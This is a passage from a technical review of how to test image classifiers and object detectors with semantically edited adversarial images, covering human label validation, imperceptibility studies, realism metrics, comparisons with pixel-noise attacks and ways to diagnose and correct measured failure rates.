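Which answers matter depends on the purpose of the test:

| Purpose | Intended label | Possible scene | No generation flaws | Unnoticed alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find weaknesses before deployment | Required | Required if failures should resemble conditions of use | Flaws must not explain the failure | Not needed |
| Imitate an attacker who must deceive a guard or moderator | Required | Required | Required | Required |
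| Imitate an attacker who must get content past a filter | Required | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Make training images | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed |

### How people judged the repainted objects

Shetty and colleagues mixed 250 real objects with 250 that their search had repainted, and showed each one to three people. A red box marked the object, and the raters said whether it belonged to a named class. If they said yes, they also rated how typical it looked, from 1 (very unusual) to 5 (very common). In the example given to raters, a yellow banana is a 5, a green one could be a 3, and a purple or rainbow-coloured one should be a 1. The researchers also told raters not to judge an object solely by whether it looked real or synthetic.

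By majority vote, raters upheld the label for 99% of the real objects and 93% of the 250 edited ones (95% confidence interval about 89–96%). Shetty and colleagues also included some objects with shuffled labels to catch raters who agreed with everything. Raters accepted 11% of the shuffled labels, though some may have been right by chance, since COCO images contain so many people.

Most real objects had a typicality of 4 or 5, while the edited ones tended to fall between 2 and 3. The search therefore produced unusual objects that people could still recognise. But the scale doesn't separate rare objects from impossible ones. A rainbow-coloured banana and a real but very unusual fruit could both get a 1, even though only the second could appear in a real photo.

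The detector also did poorly on atypical real objects, which suggests that unusual appearance explains some of its failures on edited ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because the published figures conflict. The main paper gives an accuracy above 70% for real objects rated 5 for typicality, and 35–40% for those rated 1 to 3. The supplement gives about 70% for objects rated 5, but 25% for those rated 2 and 20% for those rated 3. Shetty and colleagues don't explain the difference. Few real objects had low ratings, so their averages may come from small samples. Raters also gave low scores to objects that were hard to see, and a detector would struggle with those whatever their colour.

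The study also included no plain reconstructions, so the six-point difference between real and edited objects combines the effects of the new appearance and the generator's flaws. As in Fang and colleagues' main study, a box showed people where to look, so they may have confirmed camouflaged objects that they would otherwise have missed.

### How a few wrong labels become many false failures

Even with a label validity of 93%, the wrongly labeled images can make up a much larger share of the apparent failures than 7%. Suppose a tester edits 1,000 images, 70 of them no longer show the intended class, and the target model's prediction differs from the intended label on 200. If the model correctly classifies what the 70 images now show, the tester counts all 70 as failures, so 35% of the apparent failures are false.

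That is the worst case. If wrongly labelled images were no more likely than the others to produce a disagreement, only about 14 of the 200 failures would be false. The true share is probably closer to the worst case, because an accurate model should predict something other than a wrong label, and the search may be more likely to select images that have changed class.

The tester therefore has to measure validity among the failures. The 93% reported by Shetty and colleagues covers a sample of edited objects, and they give no separate figure for the objects the detector got wrong.

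Riccio and Tonella ran five programs that generate test images and showed people only images that the target classifier had got wrong. The table gives the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Program | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness, patches and black squares | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixel noise | 99% | 50% | 95% |
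| SINVAD | One number at a time in a latent code | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Features in a generator's first layers | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | The curves in a vector drawing of a digit | 93% | 9% | Not tested |

Testers can't rely on an image looking right, because its label may no longer hold. People recognised 90% of SINVAD's house-number images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, so only about 8% of the apparent failures were real.

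Each program made only 100 images of the digit 5 for each digit collection and 20 images of pizza for ImageNet. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images whose validity the two judges disagreed on. These disagreements removed 24% to 32% of each program's house-number images. House-number pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to read even unaltered.

### Whether people notice the alteration

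Fazlija and colleagues used SCOOTER to test whether people could tell altered images from real photographs. They studied six attacks with 346 participants in total. Each participant rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The target model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel-norm attacks.

Participants first had to read five colour-vision plates correctly, because a colour-blind rater might miss a change of colour, and then pass a comprehension test by picking the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The main task contained six attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two. For the first attack, they invited 128 people. Of these, 17 failed the colour test, 16 the comprehension test and 5 the attention checks, and 16 dropped out or had technical problems, which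 left 74. Everyone invited had reported normal colour vision, but many failed the colour test because they never chose "I don't see a digit" for a plate without one, so some of them were probably inattentive.

An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool for showing that altered images pass as real. It looks for a difference between two averages, and a small or noisy study may fail to find one that exists. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test instead. If D is the average rating of real images minus that of altered ones, the test has to reject both of these claims:

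D < −0.2 and D > 0.2.

An attack passes only if both p-values are below 0.05. The researchers set the tolerance at 0.2 because, when they repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from the first three studies, the groups' average ratings of real photographs differed from the overall average by up to about 0.2.

Three of the attacks change colours. The simplest is Hosseini and Poovendran's random colour shift. cAdv recolours parts of an image with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool gives each region colours taken from a collection of real scenes. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack changes the latent code in a way meant to preserve the layout, AdvPP is designed to keep the image's meaning close to the original's, and ACA searches more freely among the images its model can make.

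| Attack | Success against the classifier | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | Difference | GPT-4o's rating of altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | −1.41 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | +0.50 |
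| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | −0.63 |

All six attacks failed, and even AdvPP's difference was more than five times the tolerance. Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier most often but was the easiest for people to spot, while AdvPP was the hardest to spot but fooled the classifier least. In a seventh study, Fazlija and colleagues tried an attack designed to transfer between models. It fooled the classifier on only 108 of 2,966 photographs, and people still noticed the changes, rating altered images −0.52 on average and real ones 0.49.

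People rated the real photographs lower when the altered ones were more convincing. Real images averaged 0.92 to 1.03 in the studies of the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, but 0.59 in the AdvPP study and 0.72 in the ACA study. A tester who compares only the ratings of altered images would rank the random colour shift above ACA, even though ACA has the smaller difference between real and altered images.

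The ratings don't show whether the labels still hold, because participants never had to name the object. The instructions also told them to rate unusual or unnatural colouring as modified, so a purple van should score close to −2 even if it is easy to recognise. That score matters only if the attack has to go unnoticed.

### What automatic measures capture and miss

A full SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, while having the multimodal model GPT-4o rate all 2,966 images would have cost about $4.90 at June 2025 prices. GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs positively. In line with people's judgement, it rated 89% to 95% of the altered images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack negatively, but it did the same for only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. GPT-4o is therefore a cheap way to reject attacks that make obvious changes, but a good score from it doesn't show that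 people would be deceived.

Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the usual measure of realism for image generators. It runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a neural network and compares the two sets of features:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^(1/2)).

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated sets, Σᵣ and Σ_g are their covariances, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A low value means the sets are similar overall. The formula contains no labels and doesn't compare individual images. If a collection had equal numbers of cow and horse images, and an edit swapped each cow image with a horse image without moving the labels, the set of images would be unchanged and the FID would be zero, but every label would be wrong.

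Fazlija and colleagues also calculated the same distance with features from DINOv2, a newer network. Natural Color Fool had the best score (147) and AdvPP the worst (1,865), almost the reverse of people's ranking. The number of images may partly explain this result, because the distance tends to be too high for small sets and AdvPP had only about 240 successful images, compared with more than 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. Testers who compare attacks by FID should use the same number of images for each attack, made from the same photographs.

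LPIPS and similar measures compare an altered image with its original, so even harmless colour changes worsen the score. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 such measures with people's ratings of individual images and found that none worked reliably across attacks. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.46 for the random colour shift, 0.27 for DiffAttack and −0.06 for cAdv. A correlation of 1 would mean that TOPIQ and the ratings put the images in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

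Other validators learn what the target model's training images look like. Riccio and Tonella tested two that try to reconstruct an image and reject it if the reconstruction is poor. The validators agreed with people on validity in 78% of cases. They rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's handwritten digits even though people could read them, apparently because the backgrounds were no longer black. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including some of SINVAD's that people saw as incoherent patches. A filter that rejects whatever is unlike the training data is especially risky for a tester looking for rare appearances. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) left such validators out because they don't check whether the label is preserved, and used 364 human raters instead, two per image.

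A second classifier can check the label, but a disagreement is hard to interpret. A vision transformer correctly labelled 92% of Natural Color Fool's images, so the objects probably remained recognisable despite the obvious recolouring. On ACA's images, four other classifiers were right only 27% to 36% of the time. They may share the target model's weakness, or ACA may have changed the objects too much. Fazlija and colleagues describe many of ACA's outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Keeping only the images that a second classifier gets right would remove both the badly drawn objects and the failures that the two models share.

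Multimodal judges can work well on narrow questions when they have a reference to compare against. In *BabyVision* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was given each puzzle with its correct solution and a generated answer, and its verdicts matched people's on 269 of 280 answers (96.1%). In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether written descriptions matched images, and its verdicts matched people's on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions, so the researchers added a judge from another model family in case the two steps shared a bias. Adversarial Scenario Attack has a similar problem because the same model writes the instructions and checks the edits.

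Judging appearance seems to be harder. *VisionQ* (2026) asks judges which of several outputs from computer vision methods best meets a single visual criterion. The strongest judge matched the expected answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for guessing. None of these three studies used images that a search had selected because they fooled a vision model. A judge is also a vision model, so it may fail on the same images as the target. Fang and colleagues, for example, trained their camouflage against a detector, but it also fooled multimodal language models.

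### A protocol for checking the images

A tester who wants to find weaknesses can check the images as follows:

1. **Draw the sample.** Take a random sample of the failures and a separate one of the images that the model got right. If the expected validity is p and the acceptable margin of error is m, a sample needs about n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² images. With an expected validity of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 246. If there are only 200 failures, check them all.

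2. **Add controls.** Mix in unedited photographs, synthesis controls and some objects with deliberately wrong labels. Screen raters for colour vision and include a few attention checks. Don't show the same person two versions of one object, because the original would give away the answer.

3. **Ask for the label first.** Asking "Is this a cow?" invites a yes. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella offered the intended class, the class the model had predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". The tester can shuffle the classes and add "cannot tell", without revealing which answer came from the model. If the failure is a missed object, the tester should first show the image without a box and ask people what they see.

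4. **Ask about appearance afterwards.** Separate questions can cover how typical the object is, whether the scene could occur and whether the image has visible flaws. The tester needs to ask about alteration only if the attack has to go unnoticed. Asking about it earlier could make people look for edits instead of objects.

5. **Fix the voting rule in advance.** Three raters per image and a majority vote are a reasonable minimum. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time, while all three are right only 73% of the time. A unanimous rule would therefore reject many good images. Raters tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous images, however, so more votes won't always settle the matter. An image without a majority should count as unresolved.

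6. **Correct the failure rate.** In the earlier example, suppose that 58 of the 70 wrongly labelled images are among the 200 failures and 12 are among the 800 apparent successes. The model then has 142 real failures on 930 valid images, a rate of 15.3% instead of 20%. If the tester checked only samples, the same calculation uses the estimated validity of each group. The 12 images need a second look, because a model that still gives the old label after the object has changed is making a different kind of error.

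The report should give label validity, with a confidence interval, for the failures, all edited images and each control. It should also give the exact questions, how many raters were excluded and why, and how many images were unresolved. The last number matters because a validity percentage can leave out unsure answers, as it does in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which alters exercise images to stop students from cheating with AI. Annotators compared each altered image with its original, without knowing which was which, and could answer "same", "unsure" or "different". The content was the same in 97.8% of decisive judgements (95% interval 95.3% to 99.0%). For hard test images, the tester should also give the result with every unresolved image counted as invalid, because an image that people can't identify isn't evidence that the model made a mistake.

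## Measuring robustness and comparing semantic with pixel-norm attacks

Once people have confirmed the labels, a tester can measure how much an attack harms the model. For a detector, the usual measure is the drop in mAP from the original images to the attacked ones. This drop includes the effects of both the search and any other differences between the two sets, such as flaws left by the generator.

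### The fall in mAP for YOLOv3

To test YOLOv3 in 2020, Shetty and colleagues built three sets of 37,000 attacked images from COCO photographs. They measured mAP and counted the objects the detector was less confident about after the attack.

| What the search changed | mAP | Edited objects that lost confidence | Untouched objects that lost confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2 | – | – |
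| Appearance of one object | 62.4 | 75.0% | 58.6% |
| Appearance and position of one object | 59.5 | 77.7% | 59.3% |
| Appearance and position of two objects | 46.5 | 77.1% | 61.5% |

Repainting one object per image lowered mAP by 18.8 points from 81.2. Moving the object as well lowered it by another 2.9, and editing a second object lowered it by a further 13.0, to 46.5. The paper reports the total as a 57% drop, but 46.5 is 57% of 81.2, so the drop is 43%.

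When the search repainted one object, the detector's confidence fell for 61.1% of all objects. That is close to the rate for untouched objects, which implies that only about 15% of the objects were edited. Shetty and colleagues give two reasons why confidence also fell for untouched objects. An edited object can cover part of its neighbour, and a detector that mistakes one cow for a horse may then mislabel the cow beside it. Covering seems to matter less, because allowing the edited object to move raised the rate for untouched objects by only 0.7 percentage points.

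The photographs came from COCO's training set, which the detector had learned from. On COCO's test images, it scored only 46.1. Some of the 18.8-point fall may therefore come from making familiar photographs less familiar, which almost any change would do, rather than from the unusual colours. The fall on held-out images could be larger or smaller.

The table also has no synthesis control. It compares real photographs with images that have an inpainted background, a regenerated object and an optimised appearance, so it can't separate the three effects. Adding a control would have taken little extra work, because the search starts from something close to a plain reconstruction. In three traces that Shetty and colleagues published, the reconstruction did not lower the detector's confidence, which rose from 0.89 to 0.91 for a bird, stayed at 1.0 for a ball and rose from 0.82 to 0.93 for a dog.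 But these are three chosen examples, and they don't show how reconstruction affected mAP across 37,000 images.

The confidence figures are weaker evidence than mAP. A fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.98 counts as a successful attack, even though the detector still finds the object. If harmless processing changed confidences at random, about half of the objects would count as successes, so 58.6% for untouched objects is not far above the rate a control might give. A slight, uniform loss of confidence hardly affects mAP, which depends on how the detector's boxes rank by confidence.

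Wrong labels probably explain little of the fall in accuracy. People rejected the label for 7% of the edited objects, which is about 1% of all objects if 15% were edited.

### Is repainting as harmful as noise of 8/255?

Shetty and colleagues also ran PGD on the detector with an L∞ limit, and allowed it to change only the pixels inside one object's box. Their supplement gives these results:

| ε | mAP |
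|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.2 |
| 4/255 | 70.1 |
| 8/255 | 58.7 |
| 32/255 | 44.0 |

The score of 76.2 is far above the detector's 46.1 on test images, so this attack evidently used training images too. Shetty and colleagues conclude from the table that their semantic attack on a single object is about as strong as a pixel attack with ε = 8/255.

The semantic score behind that claim, 59.5, comes from an attack that also moves the object. Pixel noise inside a fixed box can't move an object or cover its neighbour, so the score for changing appearance alone, 62.4, is the fairer comparison. By linear interpolation between the results for ε = 4/255 and ε = 8/255, a score of 62.4 corresponds to an ε of about 6.7/255.

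A synthesis control could lower the matching ε further, because the pixel attack starts from a clean photograph and the semantic attack does not. If the control had scored 76, for example, the search would account for 13.6 of the 18.8 points, which is about the drop the pixel attack causes at 5/255.

The match also depends on how much of the image is attacked. At ε = 8/255, mAP fell to 11.4 when PGD could change the whole image, compared with 58.7 when it could change only a single box. Shetty and colleagues don't give the number of steps, the number of restarts or the loss for PGD, and a stronger version might have lowered all of these scores.

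The claim is therefore reasonable as a rough statement about one detector's mAP on its own training images, but it doesn't show that the two attacks expose the same weaknesses. Two attacks can produce the same mAP while making the detector miss different objects, and a detector's failure to find a car after faint noise is added doesn't show how it handles an unusual colour.

### Generated digits and certified classifiers

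Song and colleagues attacked two certified classifiers of handwritten digits, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier, they searched a GAN's latent codes for 1,000 misclassified images of each digit, without adding pixel noise.

| Classifier | Highest possible success rate for a pixel attack at ε = 0.1 | Success rate of the generated images |
|---|---|---|
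| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 88.8% |

These results are consistent with the certificates. Kolter and Wong's certificate proves that, for 94.2% of a given set of images, the classifier's prediction stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A generated digit can differ by more than that from every image in the set. For example, making a pen stroke one pixel thicker can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1.0, which puts the new image outside the region the proof covers.

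The two columns also have different denominators. The certificate's 5.8% is the share of given images for which a successful pixel attack might exist. Song and colleagues' 88.8% is the share of misclassified images on which people saw the intended digit, so it measures label validity but not how often the search finds a misclassified image. To get a comparable rate, a tester could start from a fixed number of random codes, give each search the same number of steps, and count how many searches end in a confirmed failure.

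Song and colleagues also raised ε until a 100-step PGD attack succeeded about as often as their generated images. PGD then had a success rate of 86.0% against Raghunathan's classifier, with ε at 0.31, and 83.5% against Kolter and Wong's, with ε at 0.2. People then tried to pick out the attacked image when it appeared next to a real one. For Raghunathan's classifier, they were right 92.9% of the time with PGD images and 76.8% with generated ones. For Kolter and Wong's, they were right 87.6% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits were harder to spot than the PGD ones, but people could still usually identify them. The PGD success rates assume that every digit kept its label, although Tramèr and colleagues showed that changes of 0.3 can turn one digit into another.

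### Whether robustness carries over

Song and colleagues tested whether the digits they generated to fool one adversarially trained network would also fool other classifiers. They used only digits whose intended label people had confirmed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on generated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the attacked network, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% |
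| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, certified | 95.8% | 77.1% |
| Kolter and Wong, certified | 98.2% | 84.3% |

Adversarial training made almost no difference to the ResNet, and both certified classifiers lost more accuracy than the undefended ones. The test may be slightly unfair to them, because digits that fool one robust network may do so through a weakness that other robust networks share. Still, the test provides no evidence that protection against small pixel changes helps with newly generated digits. Random colour shifts and written edits also fool models trained against pixel attacks.

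More recent evidence comes from face recognition, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. BoundStyle, the attack in *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), edits one photograph of each pair by changing its StyleGAN latent code, and limits the L₂ length of that change to β. Robust accuracy is the share of same-person pairs that the model still matches. On the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, an undefended ResNet matched 99.1% of the unedited pairs but only 39.5% at β = 3.

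Training on a fast version of BoundStyle, together with some pixel noise, raised the second figure to 50.7%. Adding the pixel noise changed robust accuracy by only about one percentage point, up or down depending on β. Another defence, which trains the model on faces with adversarial patches, lowered robust accuracy at β = 3 by 4 to 6 points for both models and both photograph collections. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model on pixel noise alone, so their evidence about such training is indirect.

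Adding pixel noise to the training did help against DiffPrivate, an earlier face attack that uses a diffusion model, raising robust accuracy by up to 9.3 points. This is probably because DiffPrivate hides fine noise in its visible edits. JPEG compression and similar filters, which remove such noise, raised accuracy by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate but by no more than 6.0 against BoundStyle. Testers can use the same filters to check whether a supposedly semantic attack relies on pixel noise.

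People also struggled with BoundStyle's images. Shapira and colleagues showed pairs of photographs to 181 people, who recognised about 85% of the unedited same-person pairs but only 64.8% at β = 1 and 33.2% at β = 3. The last figure is about as low as the undefended ResNet's. Shapira and colleagues describe their strongest settings as stress tests, and the results at β = 3 shouldn't count as evidence that the model performs worse than people.

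Some robustness does carry over to common distortions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, took a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L∞ attacks and tested it on 3 pixel-norm attacks and 18 others that they call semantic, such as fog, blur, polka dots and shifts in hue. Its accuracy was 82.9% on unaltered images, and averaged 31.1% under the pixel-norm attacks and 35.9% under the semantic ones. The similar averages don't show that the model was equally robust to both kinds, because Wang and colleagues had adjusted the semantic attacks until most left this model with accuracy between 20% and 60%.

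Wang and colleagues then trained the classifier further on one attack at a time, with three passes through the data for each, and measured how its robustness to the other attacks changed. Training on pixel-norm attacks improved robustness to most of the semantic attacks, but training on most of the semantic attacks reduced pixel-norm robustness. When they mixed all 21 attacks in training, average robustness to each kind rose above 50%, so a classifier can have both kinds of robustness at once. Most of the semantic attacks search for the most harmful version of one preset distortion, such as fog, within a strength limit. None of the 21 attacks uses a generator to repaint an object, so the results may not apply to edits of that kind.

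Conversely, Shetty and colleagues ran their pixel attack on a detector they had retrained on semantic adversarial examples. Its mAP was 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than the baseline's in the single-box test, and 2.0 points higher (13.4 against 11.4) when PGD could change the whole image. The gains are consistent but small, and the supplement gives no confidence intervals.

Other work also advises against treating robustness as a single quantity, so a tester who cares about both pixel noise and repainted objects has to measure both. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) takes models trained against L∞ attacks and tests them on 23 types of perturbation. It cites earlier evidence that, for models trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic distortions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025)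 finds that larger training sets protect models much more against changes of artistic style than against noise, blur and weather.

### Setting up a fair comparison

To compare the two kinds of attack on one model, a tester should make everything except the type of change as similar as possible:

1. Use the same images for both attacks, and make sure the model has not trained on them. Keep the objects that the model detects correctly in the original photographs.
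2. Make a synthesis control for each object and start both attacks from it, so that both begin with the same generation flaws.
3. Let both attacks change only the pixels inside the object's outline, and keep the object where it is.
4. Use the same loss and the same definition of failure. For example, the detector might fail if it gives no correctly labelled box with at least 50% overlap and 50% confidence.
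5. Run each attack until more steps and restarts stop helping, and also report both results for equal computing time.
6. Run a random version of each attack, with random noise up to ε and random mixtures of the guiding templates.
7. Have people check the labels of both sets of failures.

The control and the random version show how much the search itself contributes. Suppose a detector finds 900 objects in the photographs, 850 in the controls, 800 after random repainting and 620 after the semantic search. Of the 280 objects lost, the generator accounts for 50, unusual appearances in general for another 50, and the search for 180. Comparing only the photographs with the search results would attribute all 280 to the search.

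The search budget can determine which attack looks stronger. Shapira and colleagues gave BoundStyle and DiffPrivate six seconds per image on the same GPU. The ResNet's accuracy stayed at 98.6% under DiffPrivate but fell to 50.9% under BoundStyle at β = 3. When DiffPrivate ran to completion, at about 79 seconds per image, its strongest setting lowered accuracy to 33.8%, below BoundStyle's 39.5%. The six-second test is useful for someone who needs many images quickly, but the longer test is more informative about the model's weaknesses.

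Checking that images still match their labels matters for both kinds of attack, but especially for semantic ones. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) reports that SD-NAE, an attack that alters the numerical encoding of a text prompt, transferred well to other classifiers. But SD-NAE's images suggest that the attack may have changed what they show, in which case the other classifiers were not necessarily wrong.

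A single strength setting is not enough either, because the choice of ε can make the pixel attack look weaker or stronger than the semantic one. The tester should plot the failure rate against ε for the pixel attack and against a similar control for the semantic attack. With a part-based synthesizer, one option is to mix the object's own appearance code V with the code V* that the search finds:

V_s = (1 − s)V + sV*.

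Setting s = 0 gives the synthesis control, and s = 1 gives the full attack. The search should run again for each value of s because the best V* may change.

The two curves have different horizontal axes, and no formula converts ε into s. The tester can instead match them on label validity, by finding the largest ε and the largest s at which people still confirm 95% of the labels and comparing the failure rates at those two settings. This comparison shows which kind of change causes more errors at the same level of label validity. It doesn't make the changes equally visible, so a tester who needs unnoticed changes would have to match the settings on how often people spot them.

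Confidence intervals show whether a difference could be due to the choice of images. Shapira and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the test images, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. For a detector, the tester should draw whole images, because objects in the same photograph are not independent. The tester should recompute mAP for each draw, and use the same draws for both attacks to get an interval for the difference between them.

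The tester should also list which objects fail under each attack. Suppose each attack fools the detector on 200 objects. If 180 of those are the same, the shared objects may simply be hard to see anyway. If only 40 are the same, running both attacks finds 360 objects that the detector can miss, compared with 200 from either attack alone.

### Comparing test generators

A tester choosing between complete tools also has to consider how many failures each one finds, how good and varied its images are, and what resources it needs. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools on these points. DeepHunter changes pixels, brightness or geometry to find images that activate more of the network. DeepFault changes pixels to activate units that it associates with errors. AdvGAN trains a GAN to produce noise, which it adds to a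 photograph. SINVAD is the only one of the four that looks for new images by searching a latent space, which comes from a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator.

Mzoughi and colleagues took ten groups of 100 images from each of three datasets, using only images that the target model classified correctly. The target models were LeNet-5 for handwritten digits, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet.

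| Tool | Images | Originals with at least one failure | Generated images that failed | LPIPS | Spread in size of change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | Digits | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| DeepHunter | CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 | 1.81 | 46.3 |
| DeepHunter | ImageNet | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | Digits | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
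| DeepFault | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| DeepFault | ImageNet | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 743 |
| AdvGAN | Digits | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
| AdvGAN | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 0.72 | 25.2 |
| AdvGAN | ImageNet | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60 |
| SINVAD | Digits | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 1.45 | 57.6 |
| SINVAD | CIFAR-10 | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 4.93 | 87.0 |
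| SINVAD | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | 0 | 540 |

The failure rate per original image and the rate per generated image can differ widely because some tools make many versions of each original. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found a failure for 72.0% of the originals, but only 6.0% of its generated images fooled the model. The rate per generated image matters more to a tester who pays for every query.

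SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is meaningless because it produced invalid images, some of them entirely black, so the model's answers didn't match the original labels. Mzoughi and colleagues noticed the problem because the images were so different from the originals. Subtler label changes, like those Riccio and Tonella found in SINVAD's images of house numbers, would have gone unnoticed because the study had no human check.

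Mzoughi and colleagues measure naturalness with LPIPS, the perceptual distance between an image and its original. They observe that tools which find more failures tend to make images that are less natural. But LPIPS also penalises harmless changes, so the results show only that larger changes tend to cause more failures.

The diversity measure has a similar flaw. It is the standard deviation of the size of the change, so a tool that painted cars in a hundred different colours would score zero if all the images were equally far from the original in pixel distance. A better measure would compare the generated images with one another or count the distinct kinds of error they cause.

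It makes more sense to compare tools by time per failure than by time per image. On ImageNet, AdvGAN takes 60 seconds per image and succeeds 32.0% of the time, or about 190 seconds per failure. DeepFault succeeds more often but needs about 1,750 seconds per failure. A full comparison would also divide these times by the share of failures that keep their label. If only half do, each real failure takes twice as long to find, plus the time people spend checking the images.

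### Why a success rate is not an error rate

The success rate of a search depends on how long the search runs. If a model fails on 2% of random repaintings of a car, and a tester tries 100 independent ones, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A gradient search widens the gap between this success rate and the model's 2% error rate because it steers towards the failures.

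To estimate an error rate in use, the tester needs to know how often each condition occurs there. If p(a) is the share of objects with appearance a, and e(a) is the model's error rate on them, the overall rate is

error in use = Σₐ p(a) e(a).

Suppose 2% of the cars on a road are yellow, and a detector misses 30% of yellow cars and 5% of the others. It misses 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.5% of all cars. If the tester makes half of the test cars yellow to study them more closely, the raw error rate is 17.5%. To correct it, the tester weights each car by its color group's share of cars on the road divided by that group's share of the test set. The weights are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for yellow cars and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for the others, and the weighted error rate is again 5.5%.

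Test results can be weighted to estimate an error rate only if the tester knows how likely the test was to include each image. An adversarial search keeps changing an image until the model fails, so its results have no usable probabilities for this weighting. The tester has to draw a separate sample without looking at the target model's answers. The search can still help the tester choose which conditions to include, for example by showing that yellow cars cause errors.

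The shares p(a) must come from outside the test, for example from a random sample of the camera's footage. The tester also has to check that generated objects are as hard to detect as real ones. If the detector misses 30% of generated yellow cars but only 20% of real ones in similar scenes, using the generated figure would overstate the error. A few hundred real photographs of the conditions that contribute most to the total would be enough to detect a gap of that size.

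Precise estimates of rare errors need large samples. Measuring an error rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 9,500 independent images. When labels are affordable, a random sample of real images from deployment is the simplest choice, because it needs no reweighting and has no generation flaws. Generated images are most useful for conditions so rare that even such a sample would contain only a few examples.

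## Using the failures to diagnose and retrain the model

Once people have confirmed a set of failures, the tester can look for their causes. A single failure, such as a detector labelling a repainted cow a horse, is of little use unless the tester also knows how the detector labels other cows of that colour. A developer who knows the cause can then make training images that address it.

### Four types of failure

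In 2020, Shetty and colleagues examined the images that fooled YOLOv3 and found four ways the edits caused errors. The search that produced these images could change one object's appearance and position. The last column lists a suggested test for each cause.

| Type | Example from COCO | How to test the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | A frisbee blends into its background, and the detector misses it | Paste the same frisbee onto a contrasting background |
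| Occlusion | A toilet moves in front of a cat, and the detector misses the cat | Put a plain reconstruction of the toilet in the same place |
| Misleading appearance | A person changes slightly in hue, and the detector labels them a dog | Restore the hue and leave everything else alone |
| Appearance overridden by context | A dog near some sheep turns white, and the detector labels it a sheep | Remove the sheep, and separately restore the dog's coat |

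Shetty and colleagues give examples but no counts, so it isn't clear which type is most common. The types can also be hard to tell apart by eye. The detector might mistake a white dog for a sheep even in an empty field, in which case the context would not be the cause of the error.

The tester can find out why the detector mistakes the dog for a sheep by comparing four images: the dog with its original coat and with a white coat, each with and without the sheep around it. If the detector labels the dog "sheep" only when the coat is white and the sheep are present, the error requires both. If it also labels the white-coated dog "sheep" in the empty field, the white coat is enough. Removing the sheep requires inpainting part of the scene, so the tester should also inpaint a similar area of plain grass to check that inpainting alone doesn't change the label.

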